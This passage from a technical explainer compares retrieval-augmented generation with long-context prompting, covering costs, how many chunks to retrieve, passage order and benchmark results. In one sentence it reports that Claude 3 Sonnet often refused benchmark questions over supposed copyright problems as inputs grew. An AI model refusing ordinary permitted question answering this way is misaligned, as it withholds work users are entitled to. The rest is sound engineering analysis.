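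Their headline savings are much larger, up to 233-fold, because they assume that providers would charge less for models running with short windows. At list prices, the 233-fold saving would be 70-fold. Both figures come from a test in which the evidence is a single planted sentence, which a search finds almost immediately.

### What retrieval costs

Embedding a collection takes little compute or storage. An embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters needs about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations for the analyst's 300,000 tokens, less than half of what the 70-billion-parameter model needs to read 20 chunks once. If each of the 1,000 embeddings has 1,000 numbers of 4 bytes, the index takes 4 MB. When a report changes, the system has to re-embed only that report's chunks, but switching to a different embedding model means re-embedding the whole collection.

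Better retrieval takes more computation. A reranker with 8 billion parameters that scores 100 chunks of 300 tokens adds about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ operations to every question, roughly half as many as reading the 20 chunks takes. Having a language model summarize the context for each chunk costs more, but the developer pays for it only once per version of a document. If the model receives the full 30,000-token report for each of the 1,000 chunks, it reads 30 million tokens, which costs $60 on GPT-6.2 Sol. Caching each report while the model works through its chunks reduces that to about $3.70, excluding the cost of writing the summaries.

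A developer can also rent the search system. OpenAI charges $2.50 per 1,000 searches and $0.10 per gigabyte per day for storage, with the first gigabyte free. One search raises the price of the analyst's RAG question from $0.012 to $0.0145. The ten reports would fit in the free gigabyte, while a 100 GB collection would cost about $300 a month to store.

For a small collection, the largest expense of RAG is usually the developer's time. Someone has to choose the chunk size, label test questions, investigate missed passages and check the search again when the documents change. Suppose this work costs $5,000 and both methods are equally accurate. At GPT-6.2 Sol's input prices, RAG recovers that money after about 4,200 questions if the alternative is sending all ten reports uncached, or about 110,000 if the reports are always in the cache.

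## How many passages to retrieve, and in what order

RAG and long-context prompting are two ends of one scale, and k sets the position between them. The analyst's ten reports are split into 1,000 chunks, so with k = 1,000 the model receives all of them. Raising k increases A, the chance that all the needed evidence is in the input, but tends to lower U, the chance that the model then answers correctly. The figures below are invented, but the values of U are close to those in the analyst's earlier test.

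| k | Input tokens | A | U | A × U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 6,000 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Increasing k helps as long as A grows by a larger factor than U shrinks. Going from 20 chunks to 100 raises A by 13% and lowers U by 2%. Going from 100 to 1,000 can raise A by at most 5%, but lowers U by 13%.

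The number of chunks that gives the highest accuracy depends on the model and the search. A model with a U of 0.90 on the full collection would do best with everything in its input. A better search favors fewer chunks. If 20 chunks held all the evidence for 95% of questions, k = 20 would score 0.89, and 100 chunks could beat that only if they held all the evidence for more than 97%.

### The curve for models of 2024

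*Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (Leng, Havens and colleagues, 2024) measured this curve for 20 models. The models answered questions about software documentation, financial reports and Wikipedia articles as the input grew from 2,000 tokens (one chunk of 512 tokens) to 125,000 (about 250 chunks). The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | 2,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 125,000 |
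|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 58.2 | 74.7 | 78.7 | 83.1 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.7 | 67.1 | 75.2 | 76.9 | 76.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 43.2 | 58.7 | 66.8 | 52.5 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.5 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 58.7 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 54.7 | 52.3 | 38.3 | 15.0 |

All five models scored much higher with the first few extra chunks. As more were added, GPT-4o's score levelled off, while Llama 3.1 8B's ended far below what it had scored with a single chunk.

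The best number of chunks to retrieve also depends on the collection. On the Wikipedia questions, five chunks gave a recall of 99%, so more chunks could add little except distraction. On the financial reports, recall was 29% with five chunks, 76% with 61 and 92% with 253.

Distractors caused only part of the decline. As the input grew, Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer because of supposed copyright problems, and a model called DBRX summarised the passages instead of answering. In either case, a developer who looks only at the score could wrongly conclude that k is too large for the model to find the evidence.

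In *LongBench v2*, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) similarly varied the amount of retrieved text, from 4 to 256 chunks of 512 tokens, on 503 difficult multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5 and GLM-4-Plus did not improve significantly beyond 32,000 retrieved tokens. Both scored higher at that length than with the document filling their 128,000-token windows, Qwen2.5 by 4.1 points. GPT-4o's best retrieval score came at 128,000 tokens and was 0.6 points, or about three questions, below its score without retrieval.

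In the full-window runs, Bai and colleagues cut the middle out of any document that didn't fit, which affected at least 108 questions. Retrieval could still find passages in the missing text, which may account for some of Qwen2.5's gain.

### Better searches return harder distractors

A good search finds more of the evidence, but the wrong passages it returns are also more closely related to the question. If the analyst asks about one company's debt, a weak search might return a paragraph about office furniture, while a strong one might return a passage about another company's debt.

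*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) compared an embedding model, e5, with the keyword method BM25 on the Natural Questions dataset. With 40 passages, recall was 90% for e5 and 73% for BM25. As the number of passages grew, accuracy with e5 rose and then fell sharply or levelled off in all four models tested. With BM25, it generally kept rising or dipped only slightly.

That difference could mean that e5 had less evidence left to find. To rule this out, Jin and colleagues gave three models one passage with the answer and a growing number of wrong passages. The wrong passages came from e5, BM25, a third search method or a random draw, and those from e5 did more harm than those from BM25 or the random draw. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with retrieved ones. These results don't justify choosing a weaker search, but a developer who improves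 the search should test retrieving fewer passages.

Jin and colleagues also trained models on questions accompanied by retrieved passages, including wrong ones. The trained models lost less accuracy as the number of retrieved passages grew. For Gemma-2-9B, training with 40 passages, the most that fit, gave the best results at every number of retrieved passages they tested. Training models to write down which passages were relevant before answering helped further.

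*A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (2026), a study of combustion science questions, gives a rough idea of how much distractors lower accuracy. The search found the source passage for 43.7% of questions. Accuracy was about 70% on those questions and 50% on the rest, or 59% overall. Even with the source passage, accuracy was 17 points below the study's upper bound, which the study attributes to the other retrieved passages. If the questions whose source passages were missed are otherwise similar, a perfect search would raise accuracy from 59% to 70%, and removing the distractors could add up to 17 points more.

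### Whether newer models still decline

Some studies from 2026 still find that answers are best when k, the number of passages retrieved, is very small. In *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026), three passages worked best for questions on materials science and five for a second specialist field. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the search found the right passage for 73% of questions at k = 2 and 83% at k = 5, but answers were best at k = 3. In *AuthTrace* (2026), however, answers kept improving from 5 chunks to 15, although a growing share of the chunks was irrelevant.

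The choice of model matters as much as the number of passages retrieved. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) tested eight models on 17 simulated incidents and measured how much of the required information the models reported.

| Chunks retrieved | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 39% | 35% |
| 3 | 62% | 72% | 71% |
| 5 | 64% | 86% | 80% |
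| 7 | 68% | 94% | 89% |
| 14 | 64% | 94% | 89% |

With one chunk, Claude tended to reply that it had found nothing, while the GPT models answered from whatever the chunk contained. Extra chunks helped Claude and DeepSeek much more than they helped the GPT models, which the study attributes to Claude and DeepSeek being better at combining chunks.

U has risen with newer models, at least for short inputs. *MatClaw* (2026) gave successive model generations the same retrieved text for 300 questions about a programming library. Accuracy was 87.7% for Gemini 2.0, 96% to 97% for Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1, and 98% to 99% for Gemini 3.0 and GPT-5.2. Some of this gain may come from memory, because the models also improved without any retrieved text. According to *IRB* (2026), frontier models answer well when the top five passages contain all the evidence, and often decline to answer when the passages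 don't.

There is less evidence on large k. In Banerjee and colleagues' test on news articles, all three models did better with 200 chunks (about 51,000 tokens) than with 10, but performance could still peak between those two values or decline above 200.

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) ran a related test, letting models see more of a chemistry simulator's raw output. Out of 37 questions, GPT-5.4's correct answers fell from 24 to 22, GPT-5.2's fell from 21 to 19, and GPT-5.1's rose from 13 to 16. Differences of two or three questions could easily be chance, but GPT-5.4's token use rose from 155,000 to 410,000 per question. It is still unclear whether the strongest models of late 2026 lose accuracy at several hundred chunks.

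### Document order

Search programs normally pass on chunks in order of their similarity to the question, so a paragraph from page 200 may come before one from page 3. *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (Yu, Xu and Akkiraju, 2024) puts the chunks back in document order. The paper tests Llama 3.1 70B on ∞Bench, a set of questions about texts that average more than 140,000 words. With 128 chunks of 128 tokens, document order raised F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, from 38.4 to 44.4. With 192 chunks, it raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 81.2% to 88.7%. With eight chunks, it made little difference.

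Jin and colleagues tried putting the best passages at both ends of the input, with those ranked 1, 3, 5 and so on at the start and 6, 4, 2 at the finish. This order is meant for models that overlook the middle of their input. When k was large, it helped two small models more than similarity order did, but it wasn't compared with document order. Position has mattered less in some later tests, so document order is probably the safer default.

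Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, asked whether elaborate retrieval systems still beat a plain one that may use the same number of tokens. They tested two systems that process the document in several stages:

- **RAPTOR** groups similar chunks, has a language model summarise each group, and then summarises the summaries. The search can return original chunks or summaries from any level.
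- **ReadAgent** has a language model divide the text into pages and shorten each one to its gist. The model then reads all the gists and chooses up to six pages to reread in full.

DOS RAG (for "document's original structure") is a plain method that cuts the text into chunks of up to 100 tokens, retrieves those most similar to the question until it reaches the token budget, and puts them back in document order. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on 229 multiple-choice questions about ∞Bench documents, which average 184,000 tokens.

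| Token budget | RAPTOR | Plain, similarity order | Plain, document order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 73.8% | 76.2% | 75.6% |
| 5,000 | 79.0% | 82.6% | 85.9% |
| 10,000 | 82.4% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| 20,000 | 84.4% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| 30,000 | 85.0% | 87.8% | 93.1% |
| 40,000 | 85.9% | 86.6% | 91.9% |

ReadAgent has no fixed budget. It scored 90.3% with an average of 86,000 tokens, about the same as DOS RAG with 10,000.

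The middle two columns differ only in RAPTOR's summaries, and RAPTOR did worse at every budget. Laitenberger and colleagues conclude that original passages keep details that summaries lose. But they made the summaries with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, so better summaries might have narrowed the gap. The last two columns differ only in the order of the passages. Document order added 3 to 5 points at budgets of 5,000 tokens or more but nothing at 1,500, because a few scattered passages don't form continuous text in any order.

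They give two further reasons for the plain method's success. It favours finding more evidence over excluding irrelevant text, which works as long as the input stays within the model's effective context length. It also needs only one call to the model per question, and ReadAgent's extra calls did not produce better answers.

GPT-4o scored highest at 30,000 tokens and GPT-4o-mini at 10,000, where it reached 84.1% before falling to 81.6% at 40,000. GPT-4o answered only about three fewer questions correctly after its peak, which is weak evidence of a real decline.

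Results on two other datasets were similar. On NarrativeQA, which has questions about books and film scripts, DOS RAG scored 21.2 for word overlap with 10,000 tokens. ReadAgent scored 21.0 with 34,000 tokens, and RAPTOR scored at most 17.9. On QuALITY, whose texts have only 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, GPT-4o did best when given the whole text, scoring 91.2%, compared with 90.4% with DOS RAG at its largest token budget.

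All these questions were multiple-choice or short-answer, and each was about a single document. The analyst's ten reports have no natural order, so a sensible adaptation is to group the chunks by report, put the company's name and the year above them, and keep the chunks in their original order within each group.

### Larger units

A system can search text in pieces of one size and give the model pieces of another. In Jiang, Ma and Chen's *LongRAG* (2024), the search matches short pieces, but the model receives the whole document containing each match, or a group of linked documents if they are short. The table compares this method with ordinary 200-token passages on two sets of questions about long documents, with answers scored by word overlap.

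| Text given to the model | Qasper | MultiFieldQA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 passages | 20.6 | 47.3 |
| 100 passages | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| 200 passages | 21.9 | 50.9 |
| 1 document | 26.3 | 49.4 |
| 5 documents | 23.9 | 57.5 |
| 10 documents | 21.6 | 56.8 |

On Qasper, retrieving one whole scientific paper of about 5,000 tokens gave better results than retrieving 100 passages totalling 20,000 tokens. A whole paper keeps the title and context that separate passages lose.

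Large units use up tokens quickly, though. On Natural Questions, 200 short passages (28,000 tokens) contained the answer 91.3% of the time, while four groups of linked Wikipedia pages (25,000 tokens) contained it 86.3% of the time. The gap is larger when a question needs two documents. On HotpotQA, 100 short documents (10,000 tokens) included both needed documents for 74.8% of questions, and grouped documents took 29,000 tokens to match that. For the analyst, passing on whole reports would take at least 90,000 tokens, because the three facts are in three different reports.

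Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at around 30,000 tokens of retrieved text, whether they retrieved passages, documents or groups of documents. They used only 200 questions per dataset and models from 2024, so the figure is only a starting point for testing.

The search should still use short pieces. When Jiang and colleagues ranked each group by its best-matching 512-token piece, the top group contained the answer 71.7% of the time. With another embedding model, the figure was 54.2% for 4,000-token pieces and 23.4% for a single embedding of the whole group.

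### Filtering within a document

The opposite approach is to pass on less than a chunk. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, have a small language model process the document and the question without writing an answer. They record how much attention the question pays to each token of the document. Headings attract attention whatever the question is, so they subtract the attention from a second, unrelated question:

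score(t) = S_q(t) / T_q − S_c(t) / T_c

S_q(t) is the total attention that token t receives from the analyst's question, and S_c(t) is the total it receives from the contrasting question. T_q and T_c are the lengths of the two questions in tokens, which the score includes because tokens receive more total attention from a longer question. SAGE then selects the highest-scoring stretches of text up to a budget and passes them on in document order.

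SAGE, with a 14-billion-parameter model as the filter, kept 10% of the text and was about as accurate on the harder QuALITY questions as RAG with nearly four times as many tokens. When SAGE kept 5% of the text, accuracy was 36% with a 1-billion-parameter filter and 48% with the 14-billion one. Keeping more text improved accuracy only slightly. On regulatory notices, extra text lowered accuracy for a question about a company's ZIP code because it included other ZIP codes.

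The small model has to process the entire document, but it can reuse its stored keys and values for each new question. SAGE therefore suits repeated questions about a few documents better than a search through millions.

### Reading in batches

A system can give the model the best-ranked passages first and add lower-ranked ones only if those don't contain the answer, instead of fixing k in advance. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) did this with Wikipedia pages and Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly.

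| Pages supplied | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.9 | 82.9 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 57.2 | 83.9 | 51.8 |
| 200 | 56.9 | 83.1 | 51.1 |
| In batches, 65 to 77 on average | 57.8 | 83.9 | 52.0 |

Reading in batches was at least as accurate as reading any fixed number of pages. The reported saving of over 50% in tokens is relative to reading 200 pages. Compared with reading 100 pages, the best fixed setting, the model read 23% to 35% fewer pages.

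The method relies on the model declining to answer when a batch doesn't contain the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a false answer for 54.3% of such batches, and adding worked examples to the instructions didn't help. If three batches without the answer came before the right one, and the errors were independent, the model would correctly decline all three only about 10% of the time (0.457³). The results were good because the search usually put the right page in the first batch. When the researchers reversed the order, accuracy fell considerably. Newer models decline more readily, which should make the method safer.

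Batches work well for questions that need only one piece of evidence. The analyst's three facts could fall into three different batches, so the model would have to carry notes from one batch to the next.

### Choosing the settings

A developer can choose k using the same labelled questions that measure coverage. The coverage curve shows where to start, since there is little point in testing a k at which retrieval finds all the evidence for only half the questions. From there, the developer can roughly double k with each test, up to the whole collection if it fits in the context window.

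A developer can test whether extra chunks do harm by taking the questions whose evidence is complete at the smallest k and tracking their accuracy as k grows. The evidence is present throughout, so a clear decline must come from the added chunks, and a reranker, a filter or a stronger model may help. If accuracy stays level, only cost and waiting time limit k.

Small samples can produce a false peak. In *CARRE* (2026), which used GPT-4o to help explain why customers leave a company, k = 3 scored 96.7% on 30 cases and k = 5 scored 83.3%. On 136 cases, k = 5 scored higher, at 79.4% against 76.5%, but the difference was only four cases.

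A fair comparison of two settings counts the questions that only one of them gets right. If the first alone is right on b questions and the second alone on c, the difference between b and c is unlikely to be due to chance only when it exceeds about 2√(b + c). Suppose retrieving 100 passages gives the only right answer on 18 questions, and retrieving 20 does so on 8. The difference of 10 is below the threshold of 10.2, so the result doesn't clearly justify five times as much input.

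The developer can then compare unit sizes at an equal number of tokens. For the analyst, 30,000 tokens could be 100 chunks, 20 sections of 1,500 tokens or one full report. The developer should test passage order last, and it is hardly worth testing with fewer than about ten chunks. The best of a dozen settings will have scored well partly by luck, so the developer should confirm the result on new questions, and repeat the test of k whenever the model or the search changes.

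## What benchmark comparisons of the two approaches found

Researchers have compared RAG with long-context prompting since 2023, with conflicting results. RAG did better in early tests, but since mid-2024 giving the model the full text has usually worked better, as long as the text fit in the model's context window and the model was strong enough to use it. This change is due partly to better models and partly to how researchers set up the tests.

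### Windows too short for the documents

In 2023 few models could fit a long report in their context window, so a developer could either extend the window or add a search step. Xu, Ping and colleagues (2023) tested both options on seven datasets in *Retrieval meets Long Context Large Language Models*. Average document length ranged from 4,900 tokens for scientific papers to 85,000 for books and film scripts. The researchers took models with 4,000-token windows and extended the windows to 16,000 or 32,000 tokens with some extra training.

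For retrieval, the researchers cut each document into 300-word chunks and gave the model the five top-ranked chunks, a little over 2,000 tokens in total. They tried three embedding models and reported the best result. Without retrieval, the model received as much of the document as fit in its context window. The table shows average scores, which combine accuracy on multiple-choice questions with word overlap on the rest.

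| Model | Window (tokens) | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4,000 | 22.7 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 28.2 | 27.6 |
| GPT-43B | 4,000 | 26.4 | 29.3 |
| GPT-43B | 16,000 | 29.5 | 29.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4,000 | 31.6 | 36.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 16,000 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 37.4 | 39.6 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that retrieval helps large models regardless of the size of their context window. It did not help the 7B model with a 32,000-token window, which they attributed to small models being worse at using isolated passages.

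At 4,000 tokens, much of the gain from retrieval must come from avoiding truncation, because the average document in every dataset was longer than the window. Truncation can't explain the gain at 32,000 tokens, where only the books and film scripts were too long on average. Retrieval added just 0.9 points on those, but 7.7 on MuSiQue and 4.4 on HotpotQA, whose inputs consist of many separate Wikipedia passages. It lowered the score by 4.3 points on QuALITY, whose stories fit easily in the window. The 70B model probably had trouble ignoring unrelated passages.

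GPT-3.5 already looked different. On three of the datasets, the version with a 16,000-token window averaged 43.3 with retrieval and 43.6 without.

### Whole collections in the input

By June 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted up to 2 million tokens. In *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a model could do without a search program. In their benchmark, LOFT, all the questions in a dataset share one collection of passages. The collection contains every passage needed to answer them, plus enough random ones to reach a set size, such as 128,000 or 1 million tokens.

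The model received the whole collection, then worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, then the question. For comparison, an embedding model called Gecko picked 40 passages and Gemini answered from those. The table shows how often Gemini's answer contained the reference answer in the 128,000-token tests. The last column gives Gemini's score with no passages, which Lee and colleagues measured on three datasets.

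| Dataset | Whole collection | 40 retrieved passages | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (single facts) | 84% | 71% | 37% |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 75% | 70% | 33% |
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 55% | 45% | 10% |
| TopiOCQA (conversations) | 34% | 35% | – |
| QAMPARI (several answers) | 44% | 55% | – |
| QUEST (several answers) | 28% | 35% | – |
| Average | 53% | 52% | – |

Lee and colleagues attribute the model's lead on questions about linked facts to its ability to reason step by step across all the passages. Gecko was better at gathering all the relevant passages for questions with several answers, such as a request for every film that meets some condition. The model's scores when given the whole collection fell as the collection grew to 1 million tokens.

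The gaps on individual datasets are uncertain, partly because each dataset has at most 100 test questions. On Natural Questions, Gecko ranked the right passage first 99% of the time, so RAG's 13-point deficit can't be due to missing evidence, but it may be due to a difference in the prompts. Prompt format had a large effect on MuSiQue, where moving the question from the end of the input to the beginning lowered the whole-collection score from 55% to 39%, below RAG's 45%.

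*GSM-Infinite* (2025) found the opposite with a weaker model, Llama 3.1 70B. It reran LOFT's search tasks, in which the model has to name the right passages, at 128,000 tokens. A single search beat giving the model the whole collection on 10 of 12 datasets and tied on another. On HotpotQA, Llama scored 0.37 with the whole collection and 0.46 with search. Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 0.90 on that task with the whole collection, close to Gecko's 0.92.

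### Long context pulls ahead

A month after LOFT, Zhuowan Li, Cheng Li and colleagues (2024) reported in *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* that long context clearly outperformed RAG. They tested both on nine datasets, seven with texts averaging about 7,000 words and two from ∞Bench, whose texts average 147,000 words. RAG gave the model five 300-word chunks, ranked by the embedding model Contriever.

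| Model | Window (tokens) | All nine: full text | All nine: RAG | ∞Bench multiple choice: full text | ∞Bench multiple choice: RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | 49.7 | 37.3 | 85.6 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 48.7 | 32.6 | 76.4 | 41.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16,000 | 32.1 | 30.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 |

RAG came out ahead in four of the 27 pairings of model and dataset, but three of those leads were 1.5 points or less. The fourth, larger lead was with GPT-3.5 on the ∞Bench multiple-choice questions, where most of each text didn't fit in the model's window. Zhuowan Li and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Xu and colleagues because they used stronger models and longer texts. Switching to a second embedding model, Dragon, made little difference, raising Gemini's RAG average from 37.3 to 38.1.

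They also had Gemini classify the questions it had judged unanswerable from the retrieved chunks. On the three Wikipedia datasets with linked facts, the usual reason was that the search depended on the answer to an earlier step, as with the analyst's question about Corvane. Many questions about stories required understanding the whole text. One asked what caused the shadow behind a spaceship, but the passage that reveals the cause doesn't mention the shadow.

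For 63% of questions, models gave exactly the same answer with RAG as with the full text, whether right or wrong. A large difference in average scores therefore came from a minority of the questions.

### Questions the model couldn't already answer

In *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to fix two problems with the earlier comparisons. Models could answer many of the test questions from memory, and most researchers had tested only simple search methods.

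In one comparison, researchers asked GPT-4o 19,188 questions from 12 datasets without giving it the documents. They dropped every question it got exactly right, which left 13,628, or 71%. The filter removed two-thirds of Natural Questions and nearly half of HotpotQA, but almost nothing from Qasper (scientific papers) or QuALITY (stories).

Next they chose a search method by testing several on a sample of 1,564 filtered questions. GPT-4o answered 20% to 22% correctly with keyword search or either of two embedding models, 30% with a tree of summaries, and 36% with small windows of sentences. RAPTOR, which searches original chunks and summaries together, did best at 39%. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo changed these results by less than a percentage point, so the search method mattered far more than which of the two models was used.

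RAPTOR's lead here may be partly due to a difference in the amount of text, since it did worse than plain chunks when Laitenberger and colleagues compared them at equal token budgets.

Finally, Li, Cao and colleagues compared RAPTOR with the full text on all the filtered questions. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

| Dataset | Source | Questions | Full text | RAG |
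|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 1,113 | 79% | 65% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Wikipedia | 1,036 | 57% | 42% |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 373 | 51% | 37% |
| MuSiQue | Wikipedia | 1,663 | 49% | 40% |
| QuALITY | Stories | 2,725 | 84% | 75% |
| NovelQA | Novels | 869 | 54% | 47% |
| NarrativeQA | Books and films | 1,880 | 30% | 22% |
| Qasper | Scientific papers | 2,674 | 33% | 32% |
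| MultiDoc2Dial | Dialogues | 158 | 9% | 24% |
| All 12 datasets | | 13,628 | 56% | 49% |

The full text led to a correct answer where RAG did not on 2,287 questions, and the reverse was true on 1,294. Chance is extremely unlikely to explain a difference that large.

Giving the model the full text worked better than RAG on Wikipedia articles and stories, and on questions starting with "who", "where" or "which". The two methods were about equal on scientific papers and on "how" questions. RAG did better on dialogues and on the remaining questions, which were mostly yes/no. Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that retrieval works well on dialogues because they divide naturally into turns.

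The evidence on dialogues is thin because it comes from only 158 questions, with long reference answers that a model will rarely match word for word. When the researchers also counted which of two inexact answers overlapped more with the reference, the full text did better on 65 of these questions and RAG on 58, a negligible difference.

The two methods also made different mistakes. RAG's most common mistake was failing to find a passage and then declining to answer. When asked for the debt-to-GDP ratio of the country where a certain politician had served, it identified Nigeria but never retrieved the ratio. With the full text, the model more often found the right sentence but misread the question. When asked where a character in a novel lost his wealth, it answered "In Gambling" instead of Paris.

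### Whole novels

Most of those texts were short by current standards. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 103 complete novels, averaging more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese. A language model wrote the questions from encyclopedia plot summaries and matching passages from the novels. The researchers then discarded any question that at least one of four strong models could answer without the book. Of 11,584 questions, 1,124 passed all the filters. No model later answered more than 11.7% of those from memory.

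They compared three methods:

- **Single search.** The model received the three chunks of 512 tokens most similar to the question.
- **Repeated search.** The model wrote its own queries, up to eight, and received three chunks for each.
- **Full text.** The model received the whole novel. If the novel didn't fit, the researchers recorded a failure.

That last rule determines which method scores highest. Over all the novels, the full text averaged 27.7% across the 16 model versions, compared with 48.1% for a single search and 55.8% for repeated search. On only the novels that fitted each model's window, the full text averaged 62.4%, a single search 51.5% and repeated search 58.0%. The table shows seven of the models, and its first three score columns cover only the novels that fitted.

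| Model | Window (tokens) | Single search | Repeated search | Full text | Full text, all novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 48.8% | 53.5% | 65.9% | 7.6% |
| o1 | 200,000 | 55.6% | 64.4% | 51.7% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200,000 | 53.8% | 63.1% | 53.8% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning | 200,000 | 49.5% | 64.8% | 74.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 million | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% | 49.6% |
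| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% | 79.6% |

Claude Opus 4's score rose from 13.9% to 74.3% with no change in its answers. The first figure is useful to developers whose documents often exceed the context window, and the second to those whose documents always fit.

o1 and Sonnet 4 scored low on the full text largely because they often failed to put the answer between two required markers. With a whole novel in the input, o1 failed to do so 31% of the time and Sonnet 4 27% of the time. Among the answers that the scoring program could read, o1 was right about 75% of the time (51.7 / 68.9) and Sonnet 4 about 73%. Those figures may be slightly too high, because the unreadable answers could belong to harder questions. Still, both models seem to have missed the formatting instruction more often than they misunderstood the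 novel. A developer could recover many of the unreadable answers by repeating the instruction after the text or by asking again.

With a single search, scores varied little between models, ranging from 43.5% to 52.3% across all the novels. For two-thirds of the questions, either every model was right or every model was wrong. The three retrieved chunks made up about 0.6% of an average English novel, so the outcome depended mostly on whether they contained the answer. Of the questions that every model got wrong with a single search, 73% were answered correctly by at least one model when the models could search repeatedly.

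Among the models with a window of 1 million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as accurate on the longest novels as on the shortest, while GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were all less accurate on the longest ones.

### Comparisons since April 2026

*When Context Overwhelms* (2026) tested K2-Think-v2, a reasoning model with a 1-million-token context window, on stories, Wikipedia questions and dialogues. It varied the number of documents from 5 to 100 and the share of irrelevant material from 0 to 75%. On stories, the average F1 score for word overlap was 0.048 with long context, 0.035 with RAG and 0.050 with a combination of the two. On HotpotQA, the set of Wikipedia questions, RAG gave slightly fewer fabricated answers than long context (10.3% versus 12.3%) but was no more accurate.

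These scores are too low to support a verdict. Not one answer matched its reference exactly, because the model wrote out its reasoning and the scoring expected a short phrase. F1 combines precision P, the share of the model's words that are in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that the model used:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference answer is two words long and the model includes both in an 80-word response, precision is 0.025, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.049. If the model gives the same correct answer in 112 words, F1 falls to 0.035. RAG may therefore have scored lower only because its responses were longer.

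In June 2026, Hamilton and colleagues compared the methods on 162 questions about three workshop machines, with a separate model grading the answers. GPT-5.4 mini answered 76% correctly with all the manuals in its input, 67% with a search by meaning and 62% with a keyword search. For the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, the figures were 70%, 64% and 59%. Including all the manuals cost 26 times as much per question as using the search by meaning.

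In October 2026, Banerjee and colleagues also reported better results with full text than with RAG, both on news articles and in a fairer test on scientific papers. On news, three models with downloadable weights scored 13 to 36 points higher with whole articles than with RAG, but only the whole-article input was sure to contain the evidence. The gap also depended on the instructions. When the researchers asked for an answer without citations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with both whole articles and 200 retrieved chunks.

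### Why the verdicts conflict

| Study | Date | Better method | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | October 2023 | RAG, except for a 7B model with a long window | Documents cut to fit short windows; models poor at ignoring unrelated passages |
| Lee and colleagues | June 2024 | Nearly equal at 128,000 tokens | Full text better for linked facts, search better for lists of answers |
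| Zhuowan Li and colleagues | July 2024 | Long context, except for GPT-3.5 on the longest texts | Stronger models; only five chunks for RAG |
| Li, Cao and colleagues | January 2025 | Long context, by 7 points | Remembered answers removed; lead largest on Wikipedia passages |
| *GSM-Infinite* | February 2025 | RAG | Weaker model on a LOFT task |
| Du, Hu and colleagues | January 2026 | Long context when the novel fits | Strong models; only three chunks for a single search |
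| *When Context Overwhelms* | April 2026 | None | Scoring unsuited to long responses |
| Hamilton and colleagues | June 2026 | Long context, by 8 points | All manuals fit; some answers need scattered facts |
| Banerjee and colleagues | October 2026 | Long context | Search missed needed facts; unequal inputs on news |

Model strength explains much of the difference in results. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have the same context window and scored almost the same with a single search, but the larger model scored 22 points higher when given whole novels. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) concludes that open models generally gain from retrieval while stronger closed models do better with the full text, and describes RAG as a stopgap for models that struggle with long inputs. This fits the accuracy results of the time but leaves out cost and collections too large for any context window.

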